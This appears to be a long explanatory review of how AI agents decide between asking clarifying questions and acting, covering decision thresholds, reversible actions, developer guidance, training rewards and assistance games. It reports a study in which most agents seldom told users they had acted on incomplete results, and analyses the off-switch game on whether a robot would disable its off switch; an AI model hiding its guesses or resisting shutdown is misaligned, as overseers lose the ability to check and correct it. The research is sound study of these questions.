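When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated from each task separately, such as one based on the task's urgency and the chance that a search will succeed, always puts the right question first.

The counterexample has three tasks and a manager who is always available. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The chance that the requirement is in the records is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. With only A and B, the manager should answer A first, for an expected penalty of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for B first. When C is added, the manager should answer B first, for 7.36 compared with 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If the manager answers B first, a search of the records will probably settle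 A in the meantime, leaving the manager free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score that rates each task on its own can't rank them correctly in both.

Finding the exact best plan becomes impractical as tasks are added. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. A pair's loss minus the sum of the two separate losses is the extra loss from sharing one manager. For example, suppose two agents can do nothing without an answer, each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent agent goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2. The policy adds up the separate losses and the extra losses for all pairs, and chooses the step with the lowest estimated total.

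The main test used 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimal plan.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | |
| Same method, but ignoring the other tasks | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
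| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18 to 31% are relative to three crude rules, two that never search and one that searches exactly once regardless of the odds. A policy that weighs searching against asking for each task, but ignores the other tasks, comes within 1.24% of the optimum on average. With only a few tasks, most of the gain therefore comes from that weighing rather than from coordination across tasks. Coordination matters more as the number of tasks grows. In separate simulations, its average saving over the policy that ignores other tasks rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

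Wang and colleagues also had LLM agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol choose suppliers while a scripted manager answered their questions. The agents made the right choice in all 640 purchases, so the policies differed only in timing. When the manager was available in a quarter of periods and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than the policy that ignored other tasks. The results varied widely between the ten sets of purchases in this setting, with a standard deviation of 27%, but the paper's mathematical model predicts a saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies and the rule of always asking the most urgent question cost exactly the same.

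In this model an agent never acts on a guess, so the model leaves out the probability that the agent's interpretation is right and the harm of a mistake. An agent can use the model to decide when to ask for something it must have, but not to decide whether it could do without the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest also letting the agent proceed on its best guess and redo the work if the guess proves wrong.

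### Acting first and accepting correction

Doctors already use a version of that option when they are unsure of a diagnosis. They start the treatment and revise the diagnosis if the patient does not respond. Glasziou, Rose and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnosis using “test of treatment”*, give the example of a patient with blocked airways. If a course of steroids opens them, the doctor concludes that the obstruction is at least partly reversible. Glasziou and colleagues consider this method appropriate when one diagnosis is highly probable but not certain, the treatment works for most patients who have the disease, and the doctor can measure a result within a short time.

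An agent can do something similar by acting reversibly. Instead of deleting the customer records permanently, it can move them to a folder from which the user can restore them for 30 days, and tell the user that it has done so. If the user wants the records gone, the move saves the same 10 minutes as deletion. If not, suppose that a user who notices in time loses 10 minutes restoring them, and a user who doesn't notice loses the original 90. With d as the chance that the user notices in time,

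harm of an unwanted move = d × 10 + (1 − d) × 90

This figure takes the place of H in the threshold formulas. The other values are those of the original example.

| Chance that the user notices in time | Harm of an unwanted move | Asking window |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 95% | 14 minutes | 0.26 to 0.82 |
| 80% | 26 minutes | 0.31 to 0.90 |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 0.38 to 0.95 |
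| 0% | 90 minutes | 0.46 to 0.97 |

A reversible action is better than asking when p is above the window's upper end. At p = 0.9, the agent should move the records without asking if users catch at least 80% of unwanted moves. At p = 0.8, users would have to catch at least 97%. If p is 0.9 and users catch 95% of unwanted moves, moving the records without asking has an expected utility of 7.6 minutes, compared with 6.5 for asking first and 0 for permanently deleting them without asking. Moving them is still the best choice even if the user needs half a minute to read the agent's message.

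Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that an agent that takes possible corrections into account may need only two to four questions and corrections in total. However, the method relies on the user to object, and a user may say nothing either because the agent's action was right or because they haven't looked at it.

Trials of treatment have the same weakness, because patients often improve for other reasons. Glasziou and colleagues cite five randomised trials in which doctors used acid-suppressing drugs to test for acid reflux. The average sensitivity was 78% and the specificity only 54%, so almost half of the patients without reflux appeared to have it. If users noticed only 54% of unwanted moves, the agent should ask first at any p between 0.37 and 0.94.

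Glasziou and colleagues recommend measuring the response objectively, and sometimes stopping and restarting the treatment to see whether the symptoms change with it. An agent could similarly record whether anyone tries to open the moved files during the 30 days, rather than only waiting for complaints. If someone does try, it could restore the files or ask the user.

A trial can also harm people who have no say in it. Doctors who suspect tuberculosis but cannot find the bacteria often prescribe an ordinary antibiotic that has little effect on tuberculosis, and consider tuberculosis treatment if the patient does not improve. *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis in symptomatic adults in Malawi (ACT-TB study)* puts the number of such courses at tens of millions a year and describes them as a potentially important contributor to antibiotic resistance. They are also not very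 informative. *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults*, a review of eight studies, found a combined sensitivity of 67% and specificity of 73%, well below the recommended minimums for new tuberculosis tests. Similarly, when an agent moves shared records, part of the harm falls on a colleague who needs them that week, and the user's B and H do not include that harm.

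Some actions are only partly reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose users change their instructions mid-task, defines an action as reversible if another action restores the earlier state exactly. It also considers an agent that corrects a sent email or cancels a ticket for a fee. Neither fully restores the earlier state, since the recipient may already have acted on the email and the fee is lost. In the formula, such losses add to the 10 minutes that even a prompt correction takes.

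The agent must also tell the user what it has done, but current agents often don't mention that they guessed. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where a tool showed only some of the results, so an item it didn't show might also match. The agents acted more often when they could undo the action. In one version of the test, 12 agents acted on the incomplete results, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs where they acted. A user who doesn't know that the agent guessed has less reason to check, which lowers d and weakens the case for acting first.

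Leaving the records alone keeps options open too. Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, value monitoring a patient instead of treating at once partly because it preserves the option to treat later. An agent that leaves the records today can still delete them next week, perhaps after the user has mentioned them again. The threshold formulas leave out the value of this option because they set the value of inaction to 0.

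### How quickly an answer loses its value

Asking midway through a task is another way of acting first. The agent starts work on its best guess and asks later, when it may have to redo some of what it has done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a limit on what such a late answer can be worth:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the actions so far that depend on it)

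If an answer is worth 8 minutes at the start and asking takes 2, the question can no longer be worth asking once more than three-quarters of the agent's actions depend on the missing detail. This assumes the agent cannot undo those actions, so an answer may keep more of its value when the work is easy to revise.

To measure the loss, Gulati and colleagues used 84 task variants from three benchmarks. Each variant was made by removing information from the request about the goal (what to produce), the input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or the context. In some runs the agent received the complete request, in others it never received the missing information, and in the rest a message supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the agent typically needed with a complete request. For example, one message asked for the result in CSV, a spreadsheet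 format. The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measures the value of an answer independently of the agent's ability to notice that something is missing.

The experiment had 6,048 runs with four models from late 2025. The table shows the proportion of task-and-model pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests software tool use, SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair, and TheAgentCompany tests office work.

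| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
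| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task succeeded almost as often as agents given a complete request. Learning it at 30% recovered only a quarter of the success lost to the incomplete request. In one task, the user wanted a file suitable for a spreadsheet, but by the halfway point two of three models had built their work around a different format and had to discard three to five actions.

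The abstract generalises from this pattern, stating that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task, and that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The results for SWE-Bench Pro contradict both statements. Information about the goal given 90% of the way through the task still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, and information about a constraint raised it from 0.56 to 0.68. The body of the paper does report that late information about constraints still helped. Late information about the input did clear harm only on MCP-Atlas, where success was 0.25, compared with 0.33 without it.

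The difference probably arises because an agent can rewrite code at any time before it submits the result. The SWE-Bench Pro figures also somewhat understate the effect of timing, because the shortest tasks took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same point. Each row for MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro covers only 18 to 31 task-and-model pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, input information supplied at 10% produced better results than the complete request, which Gulati and colleagues attribute to chance and perhaps to a separate message being more prominent.

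The paper's other main claim, that input information keeps its value until about halfway through the task, is also weaker than it sounds. On MCP-Atlas, supplying the information 30% or 50% of the way through raised success only from 0.33 to 0.36, about an eighth of the gain from a complete request. The evidence is better on SWE-Bench Pro, where the information helped throughout the task. On TheAgentCompany, even complete requests seldom led to success, so we can learn little about timing from that benchmark.

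The figures support asking early, though how much an agent loses by waiting depends on the task. They do not show that it should ask before searching, because the messages took none of the user's time and always contained something the agent needed. An agent that asks at the first step may ask for something it would have found at the third. If it can withdraw questions, it can reduce this risk by asking early and continuing to search, as in the model by Wang and colleagues.

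Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on office tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it.

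The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" and concludes that no model asked at the best time. But every request had something missing, so GPT-5.2 was not obviously asking too much by asking in half of its sessions. The estimate of the best time for questions about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, whereas the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal had no measurable benefit at any point. For questions about input, GPT-5.2's average timing falls within the period the paper recommends. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell whether fewer or better questions explain the gap.

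## What rules do LLM agents use to decide whether to ask?

The models that Gulati and colleagues tested decided for themselves when to ask. Developers can also give an agent a rule, such as a line of guidance, a numerical cutoff or a reward used in training. Few of these rules include all five quantities in the threshold formulas: p, B, H, the accuracy of the answer and the cost of asking. We can test each rule on the customer records example, where the agent should leave the records if p is below 0.46, ask if p is between 0.46 and 0.97, and delete them if p is above 0.97.

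### Written guidance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. When a request is unclear, a model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask non-trivial questions where appropriate. Agents should be more careful and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply asks whether to archive them instead.

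The expected irreversible loss from deleting the records is (1 − p) × H. Leaving them causes no such loss, so an agent that minimised only this loss would never delete them. Even after the user answered "delete" at p = 0.8, an expected loss of 1.2 minutes would remain. The guidance therefore makes sense only if the agent also counts the benefit of acting, but it doesn't specify how to weigh that benefit against the loss.

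The Model Spec also recommends agreeing on the limits of a task in advance. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the agent sends one message listing its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. The message covers several uncertainties, but interrupts the user only once. OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically.

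If a program rather than a person will read the output, the model should normally proceed despite some ambiguity. The rule on irreversible side effects overrides this default, so the model can't make a risky deletion just because nobody is available to answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes concerning clarifying questions for the August 2026 revision.

Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Claude should also look for ways to avoid stopping for human input on long tasks, because waiting can take a lot of time. For example, it can pose a question while it continues to work, or make choices that people can see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

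Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* adds the option of doing less. An assistant that is unsure which Bill to call can scale back its service or ask the user, since a question can do less harm than a call to the wrong person. All three companies describe roughly the right considerations, but an agent still has to turn them into a decision.

### Prompts and fixed numbers of questions

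A developer can state in the agent's prompt when it should ask. One prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells the agent to seek clarification if the goal is "ambiguous or missing key details". A more specific prompt in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* requires the model to answer either "no" or "yes" with one short question. The model may not repeat a question or ask for anything that a tool could retrieve.

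The request about the records is ambiguous at p = 0.1, 0.8 and 0.99, so an agent that followed the first prompt literally would ask in all three cases, although only the question at 0.8 is worth the user's time. The stakes may still affect whether a capable model asks, but a developer cannot tell from the prompt how much.

A fixed number of questions is more predictable. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) notes that ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, always asks one round of questions before it starts. That may be reasonable for long reports, where a misunderstanding wastes much more time than a question. For the records, one required question wastes 2 minutes at p = 0.1 and loses 1.6 minutes at p = 0.99.

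A developer can also limit questions across many requests. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) lets a system ask about a fixed percentage of requests, starting with those that have the highest uncertainty score. How much the questions help depends on the score. Suppose four requests like the one about the records have p = 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99, and the agent may ask about one. If the score is entropy, the agent asks about the request at 0.5, where a question has a net value of half a minute. Asking about the request at 0.8 would have gained 4.7 minutes.

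### Confidence cutoffs

An agent using a confidence cutoff estimates the probability that its interpretation is right and asks a clarifying question when the estimate falls below the cutoff. *MEDIQ* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to medical diagnosis and found that simply prompting models to ask questions worsened the models' clinical reasoning. Accuracy improved when a separate component estimated the model's confidence and used it to decide whether to continue asking.

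A confidence cutoff can apply to a particular action or to whichever interpretation the agent considers most likely. An agent that requires 90% confidence that it should delete the records asks whenever p is below 0.90, even at 0.1. An agent that requires 90% confidence in the more likely interpretation keeps the records when p is below 0.10, asks when p is between 0.10 and 0.90, and deletes them when p is above 0.90.

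The second agent does have a range where it neither asks nor acts, but its asking range is symmetric around 0.5. That is right only in special cases, such as equal stakes and equal error rates. At p = 0.2, it asks a question whose answer should not change its decision. At p = 0.93, it deletes the records, which is 3.5 minutes worse on average than asking.

Ding and colleagues use a cutoff that moves with the cost of gathering information. A correct final answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each search multiplies the score by a discount γ. The agent should search if

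chance of being right after the search × γ ≥ chance of being right now

Suppose we apply this rule to the records and set γ to 0.8, because a 2-minute question uses up a fifth of a 10-minute benefit. The user's answer is right 95% of the time, so the agent asks if p is at most 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. At p = 0.8 it deletes the records and loses 10 minutes on average. The rule accounts for the accuracy of the user's answer and the time it takes to get, but it leaves out H because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so it suits factual questions better than irreversible actions.

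Ding and colleagues put the estimated probabilities in the prompt and let the model decide what to do, rather than imposing the cutoff directly. In a simple game with known probabilities, a small model made the optimal choices in 94% of cases with this information and 23% without it. Models can therefore follow such a rule when given the probabilities, but estimating them for a real request is harder.

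### Disagreement among drafts

A developer can have a model draft several plans and check whether they agree, instead of asking it how confident it is. Suppose the model drafts ten plans for the records, and each has an 80% chance of choosing deletion. All ten will choose deletion about 11% of the time (0.8^10). In those cases, an agent that asks only when the drafts disagree would delete the records without asking.

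Drafts can also differ for reasons the user cannot help with. For example, the model may not know which command deletes records from the company's database. Zhang and Choi therefore measure uncertainty about the user's intent separately. Their method, INTENT-SIM, simulates several exchanges between the assistant and the user and calculates the entropy of the resulting intents. If the simulated users all want the same thing, there is little reason to ask, even if the model's answers vary.

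An entropy cutoff still treats opposite situations alike. The entropy is 0.47 bits at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but a question about the records has a net value of 6.1 minutes at p = 0.9 and is useless at p = 0.1.

Information gain depends on both p and the accuracy of the answer. *CLAIM* calculates the entropy of the drafts before and after simulated answers to each candidate question, and selects the question that reduces entropy most. The selected questions then become training data. For the question about the records, the information gain is 0.71 bits at p = 0.5 and 0.30 bits at p = 0.9, although the question is worth far more at 0.9.

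*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain to choose questions for medical diagnosis. For each less likely disease on its list, the system writes a question that could support that disease and count against the leading one. It also writes a question about a disease not yet on the list. It then simulates "yes" and "no" answers to each question and asks the one with the highest score. After the patient replies, it updates the disease probabilities and repeats the process until they pass set thresholds.

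The score also reflects how closely related the diseases are, so uncertainty between two types of pneumonia counts for less than uncertainty between pneumonia and a heart attack. Relatedness is a rough substitute for H. It can fail when related conditions need very different treatment, just as two similar file names may refer to a draft and the only signed copy of a contract.

### Prediction sets

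Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked cutoff with one calculated from past cases. In 2023, Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model proposed several possible next steps. The robot acted if only one step remained plausible, and otherwise asked a person. For an agent that aims to include the correct reading 90% of the time, the method works as follows:

1. The developer collects 99 past requests whose correct reading is known.
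2. For each request, the developer notes the probability that the model gave to the correct reading.
3. The tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For a new request, the agent keeps every reading with a probability of at least 0.15. It acts if one reading remains and asks if there are several.

If the new request comes from the same mix of requests as the old ones, the remaining set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct reading. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although poor probabilities lead to more questions. In the case of the records, the agent asks when p is between 0.15 and 0.85. At p = 0.9 it deletes them without asking, which gains nothing on average, whereas asking would gain 6.1 minutes.

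The guarantee is an average over all requests, including those where the agent asks. If the agent acts without asking on half of its requests and all the errors fall in that half, one in five of those actions is wrong. If those actions were deletions with the same stakes as in the records example, each would lose 10 minutes on average. A developer can demand higher coverage for riskier tasks, but the method has no formula for how much higher. Derner's 2026 thresholds for robots are instead based on the penalty for each kind of error.

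### Training a model to ask

Other developers train the model to ask, so that its estimate of p is implicit in its behaviour. In STaR-GATE, a 2024 method by Andukuri and colleagues, a model questions simulated users and learns from the conversations that make an ideal answer more likely. Another model, given the user's preferences, writes the ideal answer. In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated later turns of a conversation and trained a model to prefer whichever reply, a question or an answer, led to the better result.

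How training scores outcomes affects what such a model learns. Suppose an outcome scores 1 if it matches the user's intent and 0 if it doesn't, with no deduction for asking. If answers to its questions are 95% accurate, asking scores higher on average than guessing at every p between 0.05 and 0.95. The model would learn to ask about trivial choices as readily as about permanent deletion.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, object that these methods don't measure how much each question helped. They add a reward for each question, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A separate copy of the model calculates that probability. This copy stays fixed during training so that the scoring doesn't change as the model learns.

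They also reward the decision to ask. The training data label each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets 0 for answering it directly. If a is the probability that a request is ambiguous, these rewards favour asking when

0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) > −0.3a, or a > 1/3

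The bonus therefore implies a cutoff of one-third. This cutoff would stay the same if all the rewards doubled or if the harm of a mistake (H) changed. The rewards for a correct answer and an informative question can shift the model's overall behaviour, but they don't include H either.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal, G:

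reward = (log probability of G after the answer − log probability of G before) / length of G

The model scores 0 if it doesn't ask. During training, a simulated user reveals information only in reply to a specific, relevant question, because a more helpful user would let the model earn rewards with vague questions.

If we treat the two intents as the possible goals and leave out the division by length, the question about the records has an average reward of 0.21 at p = 0.1, 0.34 at p = 0.8 and 0.03 at p = 0.99. All three are positive, so a model that maximised this reward perfectly would ask every time. In practice, training made the model more selective, cutting its interventions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, probably because the strict simulated user makes poor questions unrewarding. But the reward has no term for the user's time or the harm of a mistake.

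In this system, the component that asks questions runs after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. If the agent's first step is to delete the records, the question comes too late, so a developer would need to run the component before any irreversible step.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) accounts for the burden of asking by giving the model penalties for extra conversation turns and longer replies as inputs. The model asks when the penalty for turns is low, answers under several interpretations when the penalty for length is low, and guesses when both are high. It can also adapt to penalties not used in training. Covering several interpretations works well for factual questions, but not when the interpretations call for incompatible actions, such as deleting records and keeping them.

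Tests of trained policies often leave out the stakes too. *CLEAT* (2026), a newer method, reports how often an agent correctly judges whether an instruction needs clarification. This kind of accuracy score counts needless and missed questions as equal errors, although in the records example a missed question can lose 90 minutes and a needless one loses 2.

### Rating questions alongside actions

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Gao, Kang and colleagues (2026) have the agent rate every possible next step, including asking, on the same scale at each decision and take the one with the highest rating. In the records example, it could rate leaving them highest at p = 0.1, asking highest at 0.8 and deleting them highest at 0.99. This reproduces the three regions of the medical model without a formula if the ratings follow expected utility, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

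Woo, one of the paper's authors, argues in an essay also called *Knowing When to Ask* that a single confidence figure doesn't show why an agent is unsure. It may be unsure because every option looks bad, or because one looks good but it still has doubts. In tests on classifying goods for customs, the next step was correct after 50% of questions when agents mostly asked for the first reason, and after 74% when they mostly asked for the second. This difference doesn't show that the second set of questions was more useful, because an agent that already has a good option is more likely to take a correct step even without an answer.

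### Which quantities each rule uses

| Rule | p | B and H | Accuracy of the answer | Cost of asking c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' written guidance | In words | In words | No | In words |
| Prompt to ask if unsure | Left to the model | Left to the model | No | Left to the model |
| Fixed number of questions | No | No | No | Only through the limit |
| Confidence cutoff | Yes | Only through the cutoff | No | Only through the cutoff |
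| Ding and colleagues' discounted score | Yes | B only | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement or entropy | Yes | No | No | Only through the cutoff |
| Information gain | Yes | No | Yes | Only through a minimum gain |
| Prediction set | Yes | Only through the coverage | No | No |
| Li, Wu and Meng's rewards | Learned | Correctness only | Through simulated replies | Fixed penalty on clear requests |
| Deng and colleagues' reward | Learned | No | Through simulated replies | No |
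| Steerable policy | Learned | Correctness only | Through simulated replies | Yes |
| Shared rating scale | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit |
| Asking thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What a single cutoff loses

Suppose a developer has the agent delete the records if its confidence in deletion is above 0.97, the correct upper threshold for the original stakes, and ask otherwise. The table shows what happens if the agent uses this threshold in every case and always follows the user's answer.

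| Harm of a wrong deletion | p | What the agent does | Best choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.80 | Asks | Delete | 0.5 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 0.30 | Asks | Leave | 2.3 minutes |
| 990 minutes | 0.80 | Asks | Leave | 4.3 minutes |
| 990 minutes | 0.98 | Deletes | Ask | 16.3 minutes |

The losses in the second and third rows arise because the rule has no lower threshold. With the original stakes, this may rarely matter. If there are only two readings and the agent considers acting only on the more likely one, p is at least 0.5, which is above the lower threshold of 0.46. It matters more when deletion is irreversible, because the lower threshold is then 0.87.

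If the stakes and the time lost by asking are stable, a single cutoff can come close to the best possible rule. Suppose H is always 90 minutes and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A cutoff of 0.99 instead of 0.97 loses about 2 seconds per request on average, while a cutoff of 0.90 loses about 26 seconds. A developer who is unsure of the best cutoff should therefore set it too high rather than too low.

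Cutoffs also take little compute and are easy to audit. An auditor can check the agent's recorded confidence against one number, whereas a value-of-information calculation depends on simulated answers and estimated harms that may be wrong. But this audit only checks whether the agent followed the rule, which it can do even when its stated confidence is far too high.

tianpan.co's *Clarification Budgets* (2026), a practical guide for developers, recommends setting the cutoff separately for each part of a product according to the harm of a wrong answer. It also advises an agent that is 95% sure to go ahead and offer a way to undo the action. For the records, that is right if the user can easily restore them. If a wrong deletion loses the user 90 minutes, asking at p = 0.95 is 1.8 minutes better than acting, and if it loses 990 minutes, asking is about 45 minutes better.

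A developer can apply this advice by sorting actions into a few classes according to how easily the user can undo them, and giving each class its own upper and lower thresholds for asking.

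## How do assistance games treat asking and acting?

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Asking is one of the machine's possible moves, and a machine that plays well asks whenever asking has a better expected result than its other moves. The developer therefore doesn't need to add a separate rule about asking, such as a cutoff or a training reward.

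### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the model as a game between a human and a robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal by watching them act, and assumes that they act as they would if they were alone. In the cooperative version, the person can also teach and the robot can also ask. A game consists of:

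- the possible states of the world
- the actions open to the human and to the robot
- the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another
- the possible goals, written θ
- a reward for each state, pair of actions and goal, which is the same for both players
- the probability of each starting state and goal
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

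Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each goal is at the start. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. In the records example, θ is either permanent deletion or the archive. The agent can delete the records, leave them or send a question, and the user's actions include the replies "delete" and "keep". The rewards are the gains and losses in minutes, less 2 minutes for an exchange of messages.

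The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Finding it is extremely hard in most games where two players know different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to an easier problem, in which a single planner instructs both players before the human learns θ. The planner faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions based on probabilities when some relevant facts are hidden. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the state of the world and its current probabilities for the goals. In the records example, the agent can base its choice on p, as a doctor relies on the probability of disease.

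The easier problem can still be very large, because the planner must specify the human's reply under every possible goal. With 3 possible replies and 20 goals, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sets of instructions to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method that uses the fact that the human has full information.

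Planning is simpler if the human's behaviour is fixed and the robot knows it. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Shah and colleagues (2020) proved that the robot's best strategy in this case is the solution to a POMDP in which only the robot makes decisions. The threshold formulas solve a very small problem of this kind, in which sensitivity and specificity describe the human's fixed way of answering and the agent picks the best of its three moves.

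### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game that includes something like a question comes from research on whether a machine would let people turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action has a utility U, which the person knows and the robot does not, and switching off has a utility of 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

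expected value of (chance that the person allows the action × U) − the larger of expected U and 0

Suppose that U is +B with probability p and −H otherwise. A person who always decides correctly allows the action only when U is +B, so waiting is worth p × B. A robot that doesn't wait would do nothing below the action threshold p* and act above it. Subtracting the value of that choice gives

incentive to wait = p × B if p is below p*, and (1 − p) × H if p is above p*

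For the customer records, the incentive is 8 minutes at p = 0.8 and 4.5 minutes at p = 0.95, the same as the value of a free and perfect test. The incentive is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker. A robot that is unsure what the person wants therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, as long as the person decides correctly.

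Waiting carries no penalty in this game. If it carried a penalty of c, the robot should wait only when p × B and (1 − p) × H are both greater than c. This gives the same asking window as a question with perfect answers, 0.20 to 0.98 for the records.

### People who make mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, add human error. Their robot needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility when it is good, its average utility when it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. These are p, B, −H, the sensitivity and the specificity. Waiting is worth

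p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H

The printed theorem has Sp where it should have 1 − Sp, but the proof has the correct term. Subtracting c from the correct expression gives the medical model's expected utility of asking, which leads to the same thresholds of 0.46 and 0.97 for the records.

If the person's decision is unrelated to U, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, and waiting is never better than the robot's best other option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to a bolt of lightning that happens to cut the power. They also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

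An agent that asks a question can still ignore the reply, but in this game the person's decision is final. Handing over the decision can therefore be worse than doing nothing, even if waiting does no harm.

The five numbers are enough only if users are equally likely to approve small and large losses by mistake. Suppose half of all unwanted deletions lose 10 minutes and half lose 170, so the average is still 90, and users approve 5% of unwanted deletions by mistake. The lower asking threshold is 0.25 if all the mistakes involve 10-minute losses and 0.58 if they all involve 170-minute losses.

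Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

chance that the person allows the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A larger β means a more error-prone person. If we choose β so that users approve 95% of the deletions they want, they approve an unwanted one only about once in 300 billion times, because the loss is nine times as large as the benefit. The asking window is then 0.21 to 0.97. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests the formula is far too optimistic about users, since few of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command. People may be careful when they notice high stakes, but the formula assumes they always notice them.

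### Teaching through actions

Unlike the blood sample in a medical test, a person who shares a goal with a machine has a reason to inform it, and may accept a small loss now so that the machine does better later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values paperclips and staples in a proportion the robot doesn't know. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each staple is worth 0.51 to the person and each paperclip 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 in the first step but gains 4.1 in the second.

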